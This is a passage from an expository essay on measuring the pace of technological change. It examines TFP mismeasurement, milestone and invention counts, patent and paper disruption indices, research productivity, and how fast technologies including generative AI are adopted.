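Adding the unrecorded investment to output and subtracting what the earlier redesign contributes as capital gives true TFP, which is 100 every year. The fall in year 1 and the jump in year 3 come from leaving out the investment. A graph of the gap between measured and true TFP dips and then rises above its starting point, like a J. An unrecorded investment boom can therefore hide an acceleration while it lasts and create a false one when it ends. If the company kept its redesign up to date by spending the same amount every year, the error in its TFP growth rate would eventually disappear.

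Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If an extra dollar of software is associated with more than a dollar of extra market value, they attribute the excess to unrecorded spending that accompanied the software. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (*International Productivity Monitor*, 2026) applied this approach to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. They found that official figures understated US TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year when they counted the hidden investment tied to software, and by up to 1.6 points when they added research and organizational capital. The errors were much smaller in France, Germany, Japan and Britain.

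A rise of 1.6 points in the bias would more than cancel the slowdown in US TFP growth after 2004. But 1.6 points is the largest gap in any year, reached in 2019, not an average. The data also begin in 2006, so they cannot show whether the bias was smaller during the computer boom of 1995–2004, when firms were also reorganizing. Byrne and colleagues estimated the effect in both periods from firms' spending instead of their share prices. Counting training, branding and reorganization as investment added 0.11 points to labor productivity growth in 1995–2004 and subtracted 0.01 points in 2004–14, which makes the slowdown slightly larger.

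Share prices are an uncertain measure of hidden investment, because a firm with little competition can also be worth far more than its assets. Bounfour and colleagues had to estimate each firm's software partly from its industry's average. Their finding that the United States is unusual could reflect a lot of reorganization, very profitable technology companies, or both.

The J-curve predicts that measured TFP growth will rise above true growth once the hidden investment slows. If spending on software and reorganization levels off for several years and measured growth does not pick up, either the hidden investment was small or it yielded too little return. Within industries, the firms that reorganized most should also fall behind in measured productivity at first and pull ahead later. If researchers record the hours that firms spend on retraining and redesign, the total cost of those hours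 should roughly match the investment inferred from share prices.

Without such a record, the theory is hard to refute. Bounfour and colleagues find that US TFP growth was understated for almost the whole period and suggest that firms were still increasing their hidden investment. That may be true, but researchers could give the same explanation every year the upturn fails to arrive, unless they measure the investment separately or say in advance how long the delay should last.

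## Counting inventions, patents and papers

Counting inventions does not require price indexes or TFP estimates, but researchers must decide what counts as an invention, how important each one is, and whether to divide the total by population, by the number of researchers, or by neither. The same list can show an acceleration or a long decline depending on these choices.

### Lists of milestones

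The best-known chart of accelerating change comes from lists of great events, from the beginnings of life to the computer. The physicist Theodore Modis collected the lists from encyclopedias, museums and scientists, and Kurzweil plotted fifteen of them together in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with hundreds of millions of years between the earliest events and decades or less between the latest. Kurzweil took this as evidence that evolution, and then technology, had kept speeding up.

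People's fuller memory of recent events would produce much the same line even if the pace had never changed. Suppose exactly one important invention appeared every year for the past 10,000 years. A historian includes each one with a probability of 3 divided by its age in years. That is 30% for an invention from ten years ago, 3% for one from a century ago and 0.03% for one from 10,000 years ago. One simulated list, with the digits of pi as random numbers, has 24 inventions that are at least ten years old:

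| Years ago | Inventions made | Inventions listed | Average years per listed invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100 | 90 | 7 | 13 |
| 100–1,000 | 900 | 8 | 113 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 9,000 | 9 | 1,000 |

The average gap grows about ninefold with each tenfold increase in age. On Kurzweil's axes, that is close to a straight line.

The axes also make a line more likely. If an event happened 1,000 years ago, the next one on the list must have come less than 1,000 years later, or it would still be in the future. Half of the chart is therefore empty regardless of the history.

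Kurzweil used many lists to answer the charge that any one of them was arbitrary. This reduces the effect of personal taste, but the compilers all lived at about the same time, so they shared the same view of the past. Lists from 1900 would be a better test. If the trend in Kurzweil's chart arises because people remember recent events better, the gaps between events on those lists should shrink toward 1900, and the decades just before 1900 should be as crowded as the late twentieth century is on modern lists. Some of the speedup in the chart is surely real, since growth over the past ten thousand years also suggests acceleration, but we can't tell from the chart how much. A list fixed in advance, such as a set of open mathematical problems for AI systems to solve, avoids this bias toward recent events.

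### Inventions per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner used the same kind of list to argue that innovation had been declining for over a century. He started with 8,583 events from a history of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, kept the 7,198 that had happened since the Dark Ages, and divided the number in each year by world population. A smooth curve fitted to the results peaks in 1873.

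The number of events was still rising long after that. Huebner says so himself: the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but population grew by a larger proportion. His fitted curve, together with the population and income figures in his paper, gives these rates:

| | 1900 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 26 | 36 | +42% |
| Events a year per billion people | 15.7 | 5.9 | −62% |
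| Events a year per trillion dollars of world output | 18.5 | 0.7 | −96% |

Huebner divided the number of inventions by population because he wanted to measure how inventive the average person was. For the pace of technological change, the total number of inventions matters more than the number per head, because a billion extra people can take the same vaccine without anyone having to invent it again. In Huebner's data, the total went up.

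Huebner's choice of population is also open to dispute. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that people who produce innovations were a declining share of the world's population. In that case, innovations per head could fall even if each innovator were as productive as ever. Huebner recognized that many people lived in poor countries that contributed little to new technology, and he also counted US patents per US resident. That series peaks in 1916, 43 years later than his worldwide series, and turns up noticeably in the 1990s.

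Huebner also estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. This estimate is much weaker than his historical finding. He assumed that innovation per head would follow a bell curve, with adjustments for population, and took the limit to be the total number of events under that curve. He also fitted exponential growth to the accumulated total for 1453–1873, which reaches 90% of the supposed limit when extended to 2004. The two curves were only five percentage points apart after 550 years, so the forecast depends mostly on his assumption that the bell curve will continue downward.

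Other critics objected to the list itself. *A dark age of Innovation?* (Nova, 2005) quotes the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who preferred to track capabilities such as transport speed, bandwidth and the cost of computation. He said some of these had grown exponentially and others had not. The futurist John Smart said people no longer notice innovations such as the computation that goes into designing and building a modern car. Huebner answered, in *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Arthur Magazine, 2005), that anything the chroniclers of technology fail to notice "is probably a minor event". But minor improvements can add up. Few of the steps that made computer chips denser would appear in a general history, yet together they changed the economy.

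A history book also has limited pages, so if its authors give each period a reasonable amount of space, the number of entries can't grow as fast as invention might. But recent entries may be less important than earlier ones. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and Huebner argues that removing such minor improvements would make the decline steeper.

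Peter Cauwels and Didier Sornette used two reference works to count exceptional scientists, rather than events, in physics and the life sciences, according to Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?* As a share of population, the number of these scientists rose from 1750 to about 1950, some 75 years after Huebner's measure peaked, and then fell. Clancy notes that scientists may wait decades for recognition, which would make the count too low for the most recent years. Kurzweil's chart has the opposite bias, and no one knows in advance which bias will be larger in a given list.

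### Patents

Patents can be counted exactly, but the number issued each year depends on what the law allows and what companies find it useful to file. In 1998, for example, a US appeals court confirmed that business methods could qualify for patents, and applications for them surged, although there had been no comparable surge in new ways to do business.

A change in the law can affect which inventions are counted, as well as how many. From late 2000, the US patent office published most applications after 18 months, before many inventors knew whether they would get a patent. Arnoud Boot and Vladimir Vladimirov found that the share of patents that did not break with earlier technology rose substantially after the change; their study is one of 105 inventoried in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A likely reason for the rise is that some firms began to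 keep their most original inventions secret. If so, the patent record would show a decline in originality even though the inventions themselves had not become less original.

Even when patent laws don't change, a raw count gives every patent equal weight, but ITIF's *Innovation Doesn’t Equal Productivity, and Patents Don’t Always Represent Innovation* (2025) argues that productivity depends mainly on a few general purpose technologies. Researchers often respond by giving more weight to patents that later patents cite. This doesn't work over long periods because the US patent office recorded citations consistently only after 1947, according to the American Economic Association.

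#### Finding breakthroughs in the text

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, used the text of patents to identify important ones, which they defined as patents that are unlike earlier patents and similar to later ones. They represented each patent by the words it contains, giving more weight to words that had been rare until then, and calculated how similar each pair of patents was. A patent's score is its similarity to later patents divided by its similarity to earlier ones.

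Suppose one patent has an average similarity of 0.05 to earlier patents and 0.20 to later ones. Its score is 4, because it introduced language that later patents took up. A second patent, in a busy field that it did not start, has an average similarity of 0.20 to both earlier and later patents, so its score is 1. Kelly and colleagues call the highest-scoring patents breakthroughs and count them from 1840 onward.

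They find three waves. The first, in the 1880s, was dominated by electricity and transportation, the second, in the 1920s and 1930s, by chemicals and electricity, and the third, which began in the 1980s, by computers and communications. The first wave fits Gordon's dating of the great inventions. Fast productivity growth followed forty years later, after 1920, which fits his account of slow adoption. The third wave is harder to reconcile with slow US TFP growth in most years after 1980.

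The index measures a patent's influence on other patents, not on production, so it cannot show whether computing did less for the economy than electricity or whether computing's gains are late or unmeasured. Software and electronics companies also file many patents, so an early patent in those fields will have many similar successors even if its economic value is modest. Because breakthroughs are defined as the patents with the highest scores, the index is better at dating waves of invention than at showing whether invention as a whole has sped up.

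The results may also depend on how the computer compares texts. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) tested several methods against people's judgments of which patents were similar. Recent language models did much better than the traditional method of weighting words by rarity, which is close to the one Kelly and colleagues used. A better model would probably still find the three waves, because they match well-known episodes in the history of technology, but their relative heights are less certain.

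### Disruptive papers and patents

A different approach asks whether new work replaces what came before. The CD index (for consolidation and disruption) does this with citations. Take a paper and look at the work published in the five years after it. Let *F* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite only its references. Then

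CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it together with its references, and two cite only the references. The index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. If all ten cited only the new paper, the index would be 1, the maximum, on the reasoning that the paper had made the earlier work irrelevant. If all ten cited the new paper together with its references, the index would be −1, and the paper would count as consolidating. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham on calculating electronic structure, which also led to a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22.

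In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average score fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010 for papers in the physical sciences, from 0.52 to 0.04 over the same period for papers in the social sciences, and from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010 for patents on drugs and medical technology. According to The Economist, the finding came up in Congressional hearings and White House speeches.

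These averages also depend on the total number of papers and patents. Park and his co-authors found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed nearly constant while the total grew enormously. In a later study of 41 million papers, which Wu and colleagues summarize, the share with a disruption score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers per year was stable, neither accelerating nor collapsing.

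#### The missing references

The index overstates disruption when a database is missing a paper's reference list. In the example above, the two papers that cited both the new paper and its references would seem to cite only the new paper, and the two that cited only the references would no longer be counted. The index would rise to 8/8 = 1, its maximum, although the paper was only moderately disruptive. If such errors are more common in older records, average disruption will appear to fall as record-keeping improves.

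Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that errors in the data drove the reported decline. They found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 in the data behind the 2023 study. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published histograms, although they were still in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They then looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references. In the original documents, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

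Removing every work with a perfect score goes too far, because some did start a field. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, give the example of the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement, which cites nothing. They also object to the data Holst and colleagues used, a sample of papers from the free database SciSciNet. The original study used a commercial database, Web of Science. Of the 100 papers in the sample, 48 were in both databases, and Web of Science had the references for 45 of those. About a fifth of the SciSciNet records that Park and colleagues could check were not research. They included *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, 456 *For Dummies* guides, editorials and obituaries.

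The most useful part of the reply reanalyses the original data with the critics' statistical model, which includes a separate term for works without references. The predicted score still falls, by 0.082 for papers from 1945 to 2010 and by 0.155 for patents from 1980 to 2010. Both declines are far too large to be due to chance.

But the remaining decline of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the fall that the 2023 study reported in either the physical or the social sciences. The model also allows for changing citation habits, so missing references do not account for the whole difference. Park and colleagues call the remaining decline large because it is about the gap between an average paper and an average Nobel-winning one. That comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because Nobel-winning papers average only 0.131 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Kohn and Sham's paper scores well below zero.

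The two sides also disagree about a test with shuffled citations. Holst and colleagues rearranged the citations at random while keeping the number of references in each paper, and average disruption fell almost exactly as it does in the real data. Since random citations can't reflect a change in the nature of science, they concluded that the papers without references were responsible for the fall. Park and colleagues reply that the shuffling preserves *R*, so the two trends should look alike anyway. When they remove *R* from the index, it falls in the real network but stays flat in the shuffled one. This second test proves little, because the new index would stay flat in the shuffled network whether or not the records had improved. After shuffling, a later paper almost never cites both a paper and its references, so *B* is close to zero and the new index is close to 1 for nearly every paper.

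*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on August 12, 2026. In 2024, the critique's title had called data errors the "hidden drivers" of the measured decline, but the published title said only that they "can partially drive" it. The two universities' announcements were less cautious. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where Holst works, quoted his colleague Vincent Ginis as saying that almost the entire decline disappears, though he added that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, announced that its researchers had refuted the criticism. For papers, the adjustments remove most of the original decline but leave a smaller one, which supports a position between the two.

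#### Other doubts about the index

Longer reference lists can also lower the score. If authors begin to cite more old work out of habit, ten more papers might mention a reference of the earlier example paper, which had an index of 0.4. *R* would rise from 2 to 12 and the index would fall to 4/20 = 0.2, although the paper had influenced the same people. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) examines this problem. The Economist reports that Alexander Petersen, who co-wrote that paper, and his colleagues later reanalyzed the data and found that disruption may even have increased between 2005 and 2015. Wu and colleagues answer that Petersen's data start in 1995, after the steepest part of the decline, and leave out papers with fewer than ten references.

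Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) found in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* that many citations were missing at the beginning and end of the patent data. When they restored these citations, disruption rose in several fields related to computing and information.

Wu and colleagues conclude from the 105 studies they collected that the evidence consistently points toward decline. Three of the five researchers also wrote the 2023 study, and the group found most of the research by searching for work that cited four earlier papers on disruption. Many of the 105 studies use the same few databases and some version of the same index, so they share its faults and are far from independent.

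The studies that don't use citations are more informative. One, based on the text of US patents, found that the patents' average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others report declines in the originality of car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. A single cause is unlikely to have made all of these less original. A simpler possible explanation is that the first items in any dataset have few recorded predecessors and so tend to look new. In the study of phones, each company's earliest products scored highest.

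Wu and colleagues argue that a purely mechanical effect wouldn't leave exceptions, and they list several. For instance, fetal surgery became more disruptive, and so did AI research after 2014. But another study found that AI patents became less disruptive in nearly every subcategory over the past two decades, a period that overlaps with the rise Wu and colleagues found in AI papers.

Some critics reject disruption scores altogether. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) wrote *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* in response to a paper in *Science* that had used the scores to connect slower innovation with the end of mandatory retirement for academics. Their objection also applies to measuring the pace of technology, because whether authors stop citing older work is at best indirect evidence of how much a new idea lets people do.

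### Output per researcher

Inventions can keep coming at a steady rate while each one takes more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study that appeared in its final form in 2020, measure this with a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If a technology improves by the same percentage every year while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved. Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. This gives the number of people the money could have hired, not the number actually employed, so spending on laboratory equipment counts as if it paid for researchers.

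Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth of around 35% a year held for nearly half a century. But keeping it up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. For the seed yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, research productivity fell by about 5% a year, halving every 14 years. They found a similar decline in the lives saved by research on cancer and heart disease.

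"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses total factor productivity (TFP) growth as the output of research for the US economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Because research productivity is TFP growth divided by research effort, it would have fallen 23-fold even if TFP growth had stayed constant. Slower TFP growth accounts for the rest of the decline, a factor of less than two.

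#### Which kind of growth?

All these figures measure output as percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Clancy uses corn to show how much this choice of measure matters. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. Because yields were higher by the end, the same yearly gain had dropped from 1.5% to 1.0%, so researchers' productivity measured in percentage growth had fallen by a third.

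The disagreement is much larger for chips. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to expect doubling a chip's density to take the same effort after 25 doublings as after none. If density doubles every two years, it grows about a million-fold in forty years, and so does the amount added each year. Even with 18 times as many researchers, the yearly addition per researcher has grown more than 50,000-fold.

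| | Percentage growth per researcher | Yearly addition per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Corn yields, 1980–2008 | Falls by a third | About constant |
| Chip density, since the early 1970s | Falls 18-fold | Rises more than 50,000-fold |
| US TFP, since the 1930s | Falls 41-fold | Falls more than 10-fold |

The last row is a rough estimate that combines Bloom and colleagues' figure for research effort with Philippon and his co-authors' figures for yearly additions. Those additions have been fairly steady since the war and were at most a few times smaller before it, so they can't have kept up with a 23-fold rise in effort. Treating growth as additive removes the decline in research productivity for corn and reverses it for chips, but the decline remains for the economy as a whole.

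Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel make a more basic objection, which Clancy summarizes. They argue that technology advances mostly when people create new categories of things, which studies of one category at a time miss. Breeding faster horses may get harder, but that stops mattering once someone invents the car. Guzey and Rischel also reject TFP as a measure of innovation, so they would not accept the economy-wide result as an answer.

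Bloom and colleagues use two other measures that allow for new categories. The first is years of life saved, which count the same whether the treatment was surgery, chemotherapy or a new kind of drug. Research effort per year of life saved still rose. The second is the sales of firms, which can switch to any profitable product. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of firms, by an average of around 10% a year. Clancy cites similar results for firms in Germany and China, but points out that a company's sales can also grow because it enters a larger market. Lives saved, company sales and TFP are all imperfect measures, but their faults are quite different, and all three show research effort growing faster than its results.

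Technology can keep improving at a steady rate while research productivity falls, as long as research effort grows enough to compensate. Chip companies hired enough additional researchers to keep chip density growing steadily for decades, even as research productivity in the industry fell sharply. If research productivity keeps falling by about 5% a year, effort has to grow by about 5% a year to hold percentage growth steady, and faster than that to raise it.

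This accounting can help test whether AI raises research productivity. If a skilled researcher earns $200,000, a laboratory that spends $100 million on computing adds 500 researchers to Bloom and colleagues' count. AI would raise research productivity only if it produced more than those 500 people would have. If it only matched their output, the number of discoveries could rise with the budget while research productivity did not change.

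### When papers and patents become cheap to write

Paper counts were becoming a less useful measure of discovery before AI could write papers. Clancy reports that the number of papers per author hardly changed in the twentieth century and has risen slowly since. *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?* (Matthews 2025) reports a larger increase, an estimate by the information scientist Vincent Larivière that papers per researcher roughly doubled from 1996 to 2023. Nearly all of that period came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so AI can't explain much of the rise. The average researcher is also unlikely to have been making twice as many discoveries.

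AI has since made writing papers even easier. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues searched biomedical abstracts for words that suddenly became popular after ChatGPT appeared, such as "delves". They estimated in 2025 that people had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* the same year that researchers who seemed to have adopted language models then posted at least a third more manuscripts. Polished writing had been a sign of a stronger paper, but among the AI-assisted manuscripts it was a sign of a weaker one.

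Some of the extra papers may contain good work that would otherwise have gone unpublished, particularly from researchers who find it hard to write in English. But a one-third increase in manuscripts is not evidence that researchers did a third more science. The same applies to patents, although filing fees and examination limit their numbers more.

Dividing the count by the number of researchers makes this worse, because the result will look like a jump in research productivity. Language models could also distort measures based on text and citations. If many inventors use the same few models to draft their patents, the texts will become more alike, and text comparisons could overstate how similar the ideas are. If the models tend to suggest famous papers as references, more authors will cite the same old work and disruption scores will fall. Researchers would need to check any sudden change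 in either measure after 2022 against a sample of documents that experts have read.

The disruption index also lags because it uses five years of later citations. A paper from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, won't have a complete score until 2028.

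## Whether new technologies reach households faster

Patents and papers record ideas, whether or not anyone uses them. A popular chart tracks use instead, with a curve for each product showing the share of American homes that had it each year. The telephone's curve climbs unevenly for most of the twentieth century, those for radio and television rise much more steeply, and the smartphone's is almost vertical. Many people take this as proof that technological change is speeding up.

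*Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, compares the adoption of generative AI, the smartphone, the internet, the car and electricity by years since introduction. It counts electricity from 1882, when Thomas Edison opened the first US power plant. By that count, electricity took about three decades to reach 10% of homes and about four to reach a third, but Block wrote that it took 40 years to reach 90%. Both figures can be right only if Block started counting around 1910, after the slowest part of electricity's spread.

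### S-curves and starting clocks

The share of homes with a product usually follows an S-curve. It rises slowly while only enthusiasts buy, then quickly, then slowly again as the last households come round. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, trace the usual formula to a 1957 study of hybrid corn on American farms:

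share at time t = c / (1 + e^−(a + s·t))

Here c is the ceiling (the largest share the product will ever reach), s is the speed, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/s years, so a product with s = 0.4 needs 11 years.

The curve has no starting point, because its formula gives a share above zero for any past date. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to measure from the invention, the first sale, or the date when the product reaches some threshold, such as 10%.

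The table gives approximate dates for four products. The shares for the first three come from Census Bureau figures for households, and those for smartphones come from surveys of adults, mostly by the Pew Research Center. The two dates marked "about" are rough estimates, because the Census series for telephones starts in 1920 and Pew's series for smartphones starts in 2011.

| | Invented | On sale | 10% | 50% | 90% |
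|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 1877 | about 1905 | 1946 | 1970 |
| Radio | 1895 | 1920 | 1925 | 1931 | 1947 |
| Television | 1927 | 1939 | 1950 | 1954 | 1962 |
| Smartphone | 1992 | 1994 | about 2009 | 2013 | 2023 |

The telephone took 70 years from invention to reach 50% adoption, radio took 36, television 27 and the smartphone 21. Each product spread faster than the one before it, as in the popular chart. The times from first sale to 50% adoption are 69, 11, 15 and 19 years. The telephone is still the slowest by this measure, but television took longer than radio, and the smartphone took longer than television.

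The date of first sale is a matter of judgment. In the table, the first smartphone is IBM's Simon, a touchscreen phone that could send email. Counting from the iPhone in 2007 instead cuts the smartphone's time from 19 years to 6, which moves it from slower than television to the fastest of the four. Television's 15 years include the Second World War, when American factories stopped making sets.

Measuring from 10% adoption avoids these arguments, but it gives a third ranking. Television and the smartphone both took about 4 years to go from 10% to 50%, compared with 6 for radio and about 40 for the telephone. Television went from 10% to 90% in 12 years and the smartphone in 14, so television in the 1950s spread at least as fast as the smartphone in the 2010s. Only the telephone is slow by every measure, partly because of the Great Depression, when the share of homes with a telephone fell from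 about 42% in 1929 to 31% in 1933.

### Why recent curves look steeper

The chart shows only products that succeeded, so it leaves out failures such as 3-D television, which manufacturers gave up on within a decade. It also has a less obvious bias, because a recent product can appear on it only if it succeeded quickly.

The average time new products take to reach half of homes can appear to fall even when adoption is not speeding up, because slower recent products have not yet reached that level and are left out of the average. In a hypothetical example, three household products are introduced in 1960, three in 1980 and three in 2000. In each group, one product takes 10 years to reach half of homes, one takes 30 and one takes 50. By 2020, all three products from 1960 have reached half of homes, in an average of 30 years. Only the two faster products from 1980 have done so, in an average of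 20 years, and only the fastest product from 2000 has, in 10 years. A chart drawn in 2020 would therefore show the average falling by two-thirds.

Many versions of the chart also mix data on households with data on people. A household needs only one smartphone to count as having one. If half of adults own a smartphone, and the adults in each home decide independently, 75% of two-adult homes have at least one. In 2021 the Census Bureau found smartphones in 90% of households, while Pew found that 85% of adults had one. Company figures count accounts or users instead, and one person can have several accounts.

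Some products also couldn't spread until infrastructure was built. A telephone company had to run a line to each home. When television arrived, more than 90% of American homes already had electricity, up from about a third in 1920. People could use ChatGPT on phones and computers they already owned, so its measured adoption time leaves out the decades it took to build the networks and sell the devices.

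Prices and incomes also affect how fast a product spreads. If a product's price falls 10% a year while incomes rise 2%, its price relative to income halves in five and a half years. If the price stays the same, that takes 35 years. The product with the falling price will have a steeper adoption curve even if households are no keener on new things. Falling prices often come from better production methods, so they are partly technological change. But rising incomes would speed up sales of an old invention just as well as a new one.

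### Household durables from 1923 to 1996

Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, tested whether new products spread faster than older ones did, using 31 electrical household products sold in the United States over 74 years. He estimated the speed of adoption and the ceiling, meaning the share of homes that would eventually adopt, for all 31 products in a single model. This matters for young products because their ceilings are uncertain. A product in 20% of homes might be most of the way to a ceiling of 25% or a quarter of the way to a ceiling of 80%.

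He found that diffusion had sped up. Diffusion speed, s, averaged about 0.48 and rose by about 0.09 per decade. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, while one that reached 5% in 1980 took an estimated 6.9 years, half as long. Diffusion speed therefore grew by about 2% a year.

Van den Bulte then found that purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the kinds of product on sale explained almost all the differences in speed. No trend remained once he allowed for these factors, so he could explain it without supposing that Americans had become more eager for new products.

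Products that needed expensive networks (radio, television and cell phones) or came in competing standards (personal computers and video recorders) spread faster than others once they had reached 5% of households, which is a little surprising. Perhaps these obstacles held them back earlier, before the measurement began at 5%. Television took 11 years to get from its first sale to 10% of homes, almost as long as it then took to get from 10% to 90%.

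Products with competing standards appear only late in the data, so with 31 products it is hard to separate the effect of competing standards from that of the date. Purchasing power also rose largely because of earlier technological change, so the study doesn't rule out technology as a cause of faster adoption. It still weakens the usual reading of the chart, because richer households would have bought new products sooner even if inventors had been no more productive than before.

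### Shorter waits and wider gaps across countries

Outside a few rich countries, household records rarely go back far. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, instead used national data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries to estimate the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags.

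Records often lack the date a technology arrived, so the method estimates it from the shape of the curve of the technology's use over time. Use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and then more slowly. If growth is slowing faster in one country than in another, after allowing for differences in income, the technology probably arrived more recently in the first. The estimate depends on the assumption that the curve has the same basic shape everywhere.

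Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and also measured how intensively each country uses a technology after it arrives. Two countries may get the telephone in the same decade, but one may end up with five times as many lines relative to the size of its economy. On a graph, a longer lag moves a country's curve to the right, while less intensive use moves it down.

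The average lag was 42 years, and it fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones. But non-Western countries used the technologies on average 47% as intensively as Western ones, and this gap was wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these patterns would have made the income gap between the two groups 2.9 times as large between 1820 and 2000, compared with an actual increase to 3.9 times. The divergence was largely due to slow arrival in the nineteenth century and to low intensity of use in the twentieth. A chart of arrival dates would therefore show poor countries catching up but would miss the widening gap in use.

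Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow the usual S-curve when the data include how much each adopter uses them. A home can get its first television only once, but it can buy more sets later, and it can use more electricity every year.

Fink and colleagues updated the estimates to include mobile networks, electric cars, and wind and solar power, for a total of 31 technologies. Some of their results are below. The last column shows how intensively developing economies use each technology compared with advanced ones.

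| | Invented | Average lag, years | Relative intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Across all 31 technologies, the lag was about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented. At that rate, the lag halves about every 62 years. Solar power was an exception because it took longer to arrive than the telephone. Electric cars had an average lag of 37 years, but only because the lag is measured from a 1973 General Motors prototype. ITIF dates the invention of electric cars to about a century ago, and measuring from then would add roughly sixty years to the lag.

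The 4G figures need particular care because the data end in 2023, so no country could have a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that got 4G late or have short records may be missing. The estimates cover only 32 countries, and for at least a tenth of them, the estimates put 4G's arrival before its invention. The 135% is even weaker evidence because, for mobile networks, Fink and colleagues measured how many people live within range of a signal, not how many use it. The low figure for cellphones is a better guide to use.

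Faster adoption may have similar causes between countries and within one. In an earlier paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Comin and Hobijn found that the spread of technology had sped up markedly since the Second World War because countries had become more alike in education, type of government and openness to trade. As with American households, the speedup came largely from changes in the adopters.

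### Generative AI at the same age

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, designed their survey to allow comparison with earlier technologies. They asked Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI in almost the same words that the Census Bureau had used for computers in 1984. The two main surveys each had about 5,000 respondents from an online panel, weighted to match the population.

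Two years after ChatGPT's release, 39% of respondents used generative AI at work or at home. The comparable figures were 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the personal computer after three (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The difference was smaller at work. In 1984, three years after the first IBM PC, 25% of workers used a computer for their job, and in 2024 about 27% used generative AI.

The latest figures, from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, are for August 2026, when 60.8% of adults under 65 used generative AI and 40.5% of workers used it for their job. According to the tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took.

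These comparisons count from the first mass-market product, which is reasonable, but other starting points are possible. The Apple II went on sale in 1977, seven years before the 1984 computer survey. Baily and colleagues date the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to 2017, seven years before the 2024 AI survey. Counting from those dates, computers and generative AI reached about a quarter of workers at the same age. Starting dates for the internet also vary. Bick and colleagues use 1995, when the network opened fully to commercial traffic, but Fink and colleagues use 1983, which would make the internet fourteen years old in the comparison instead of two.

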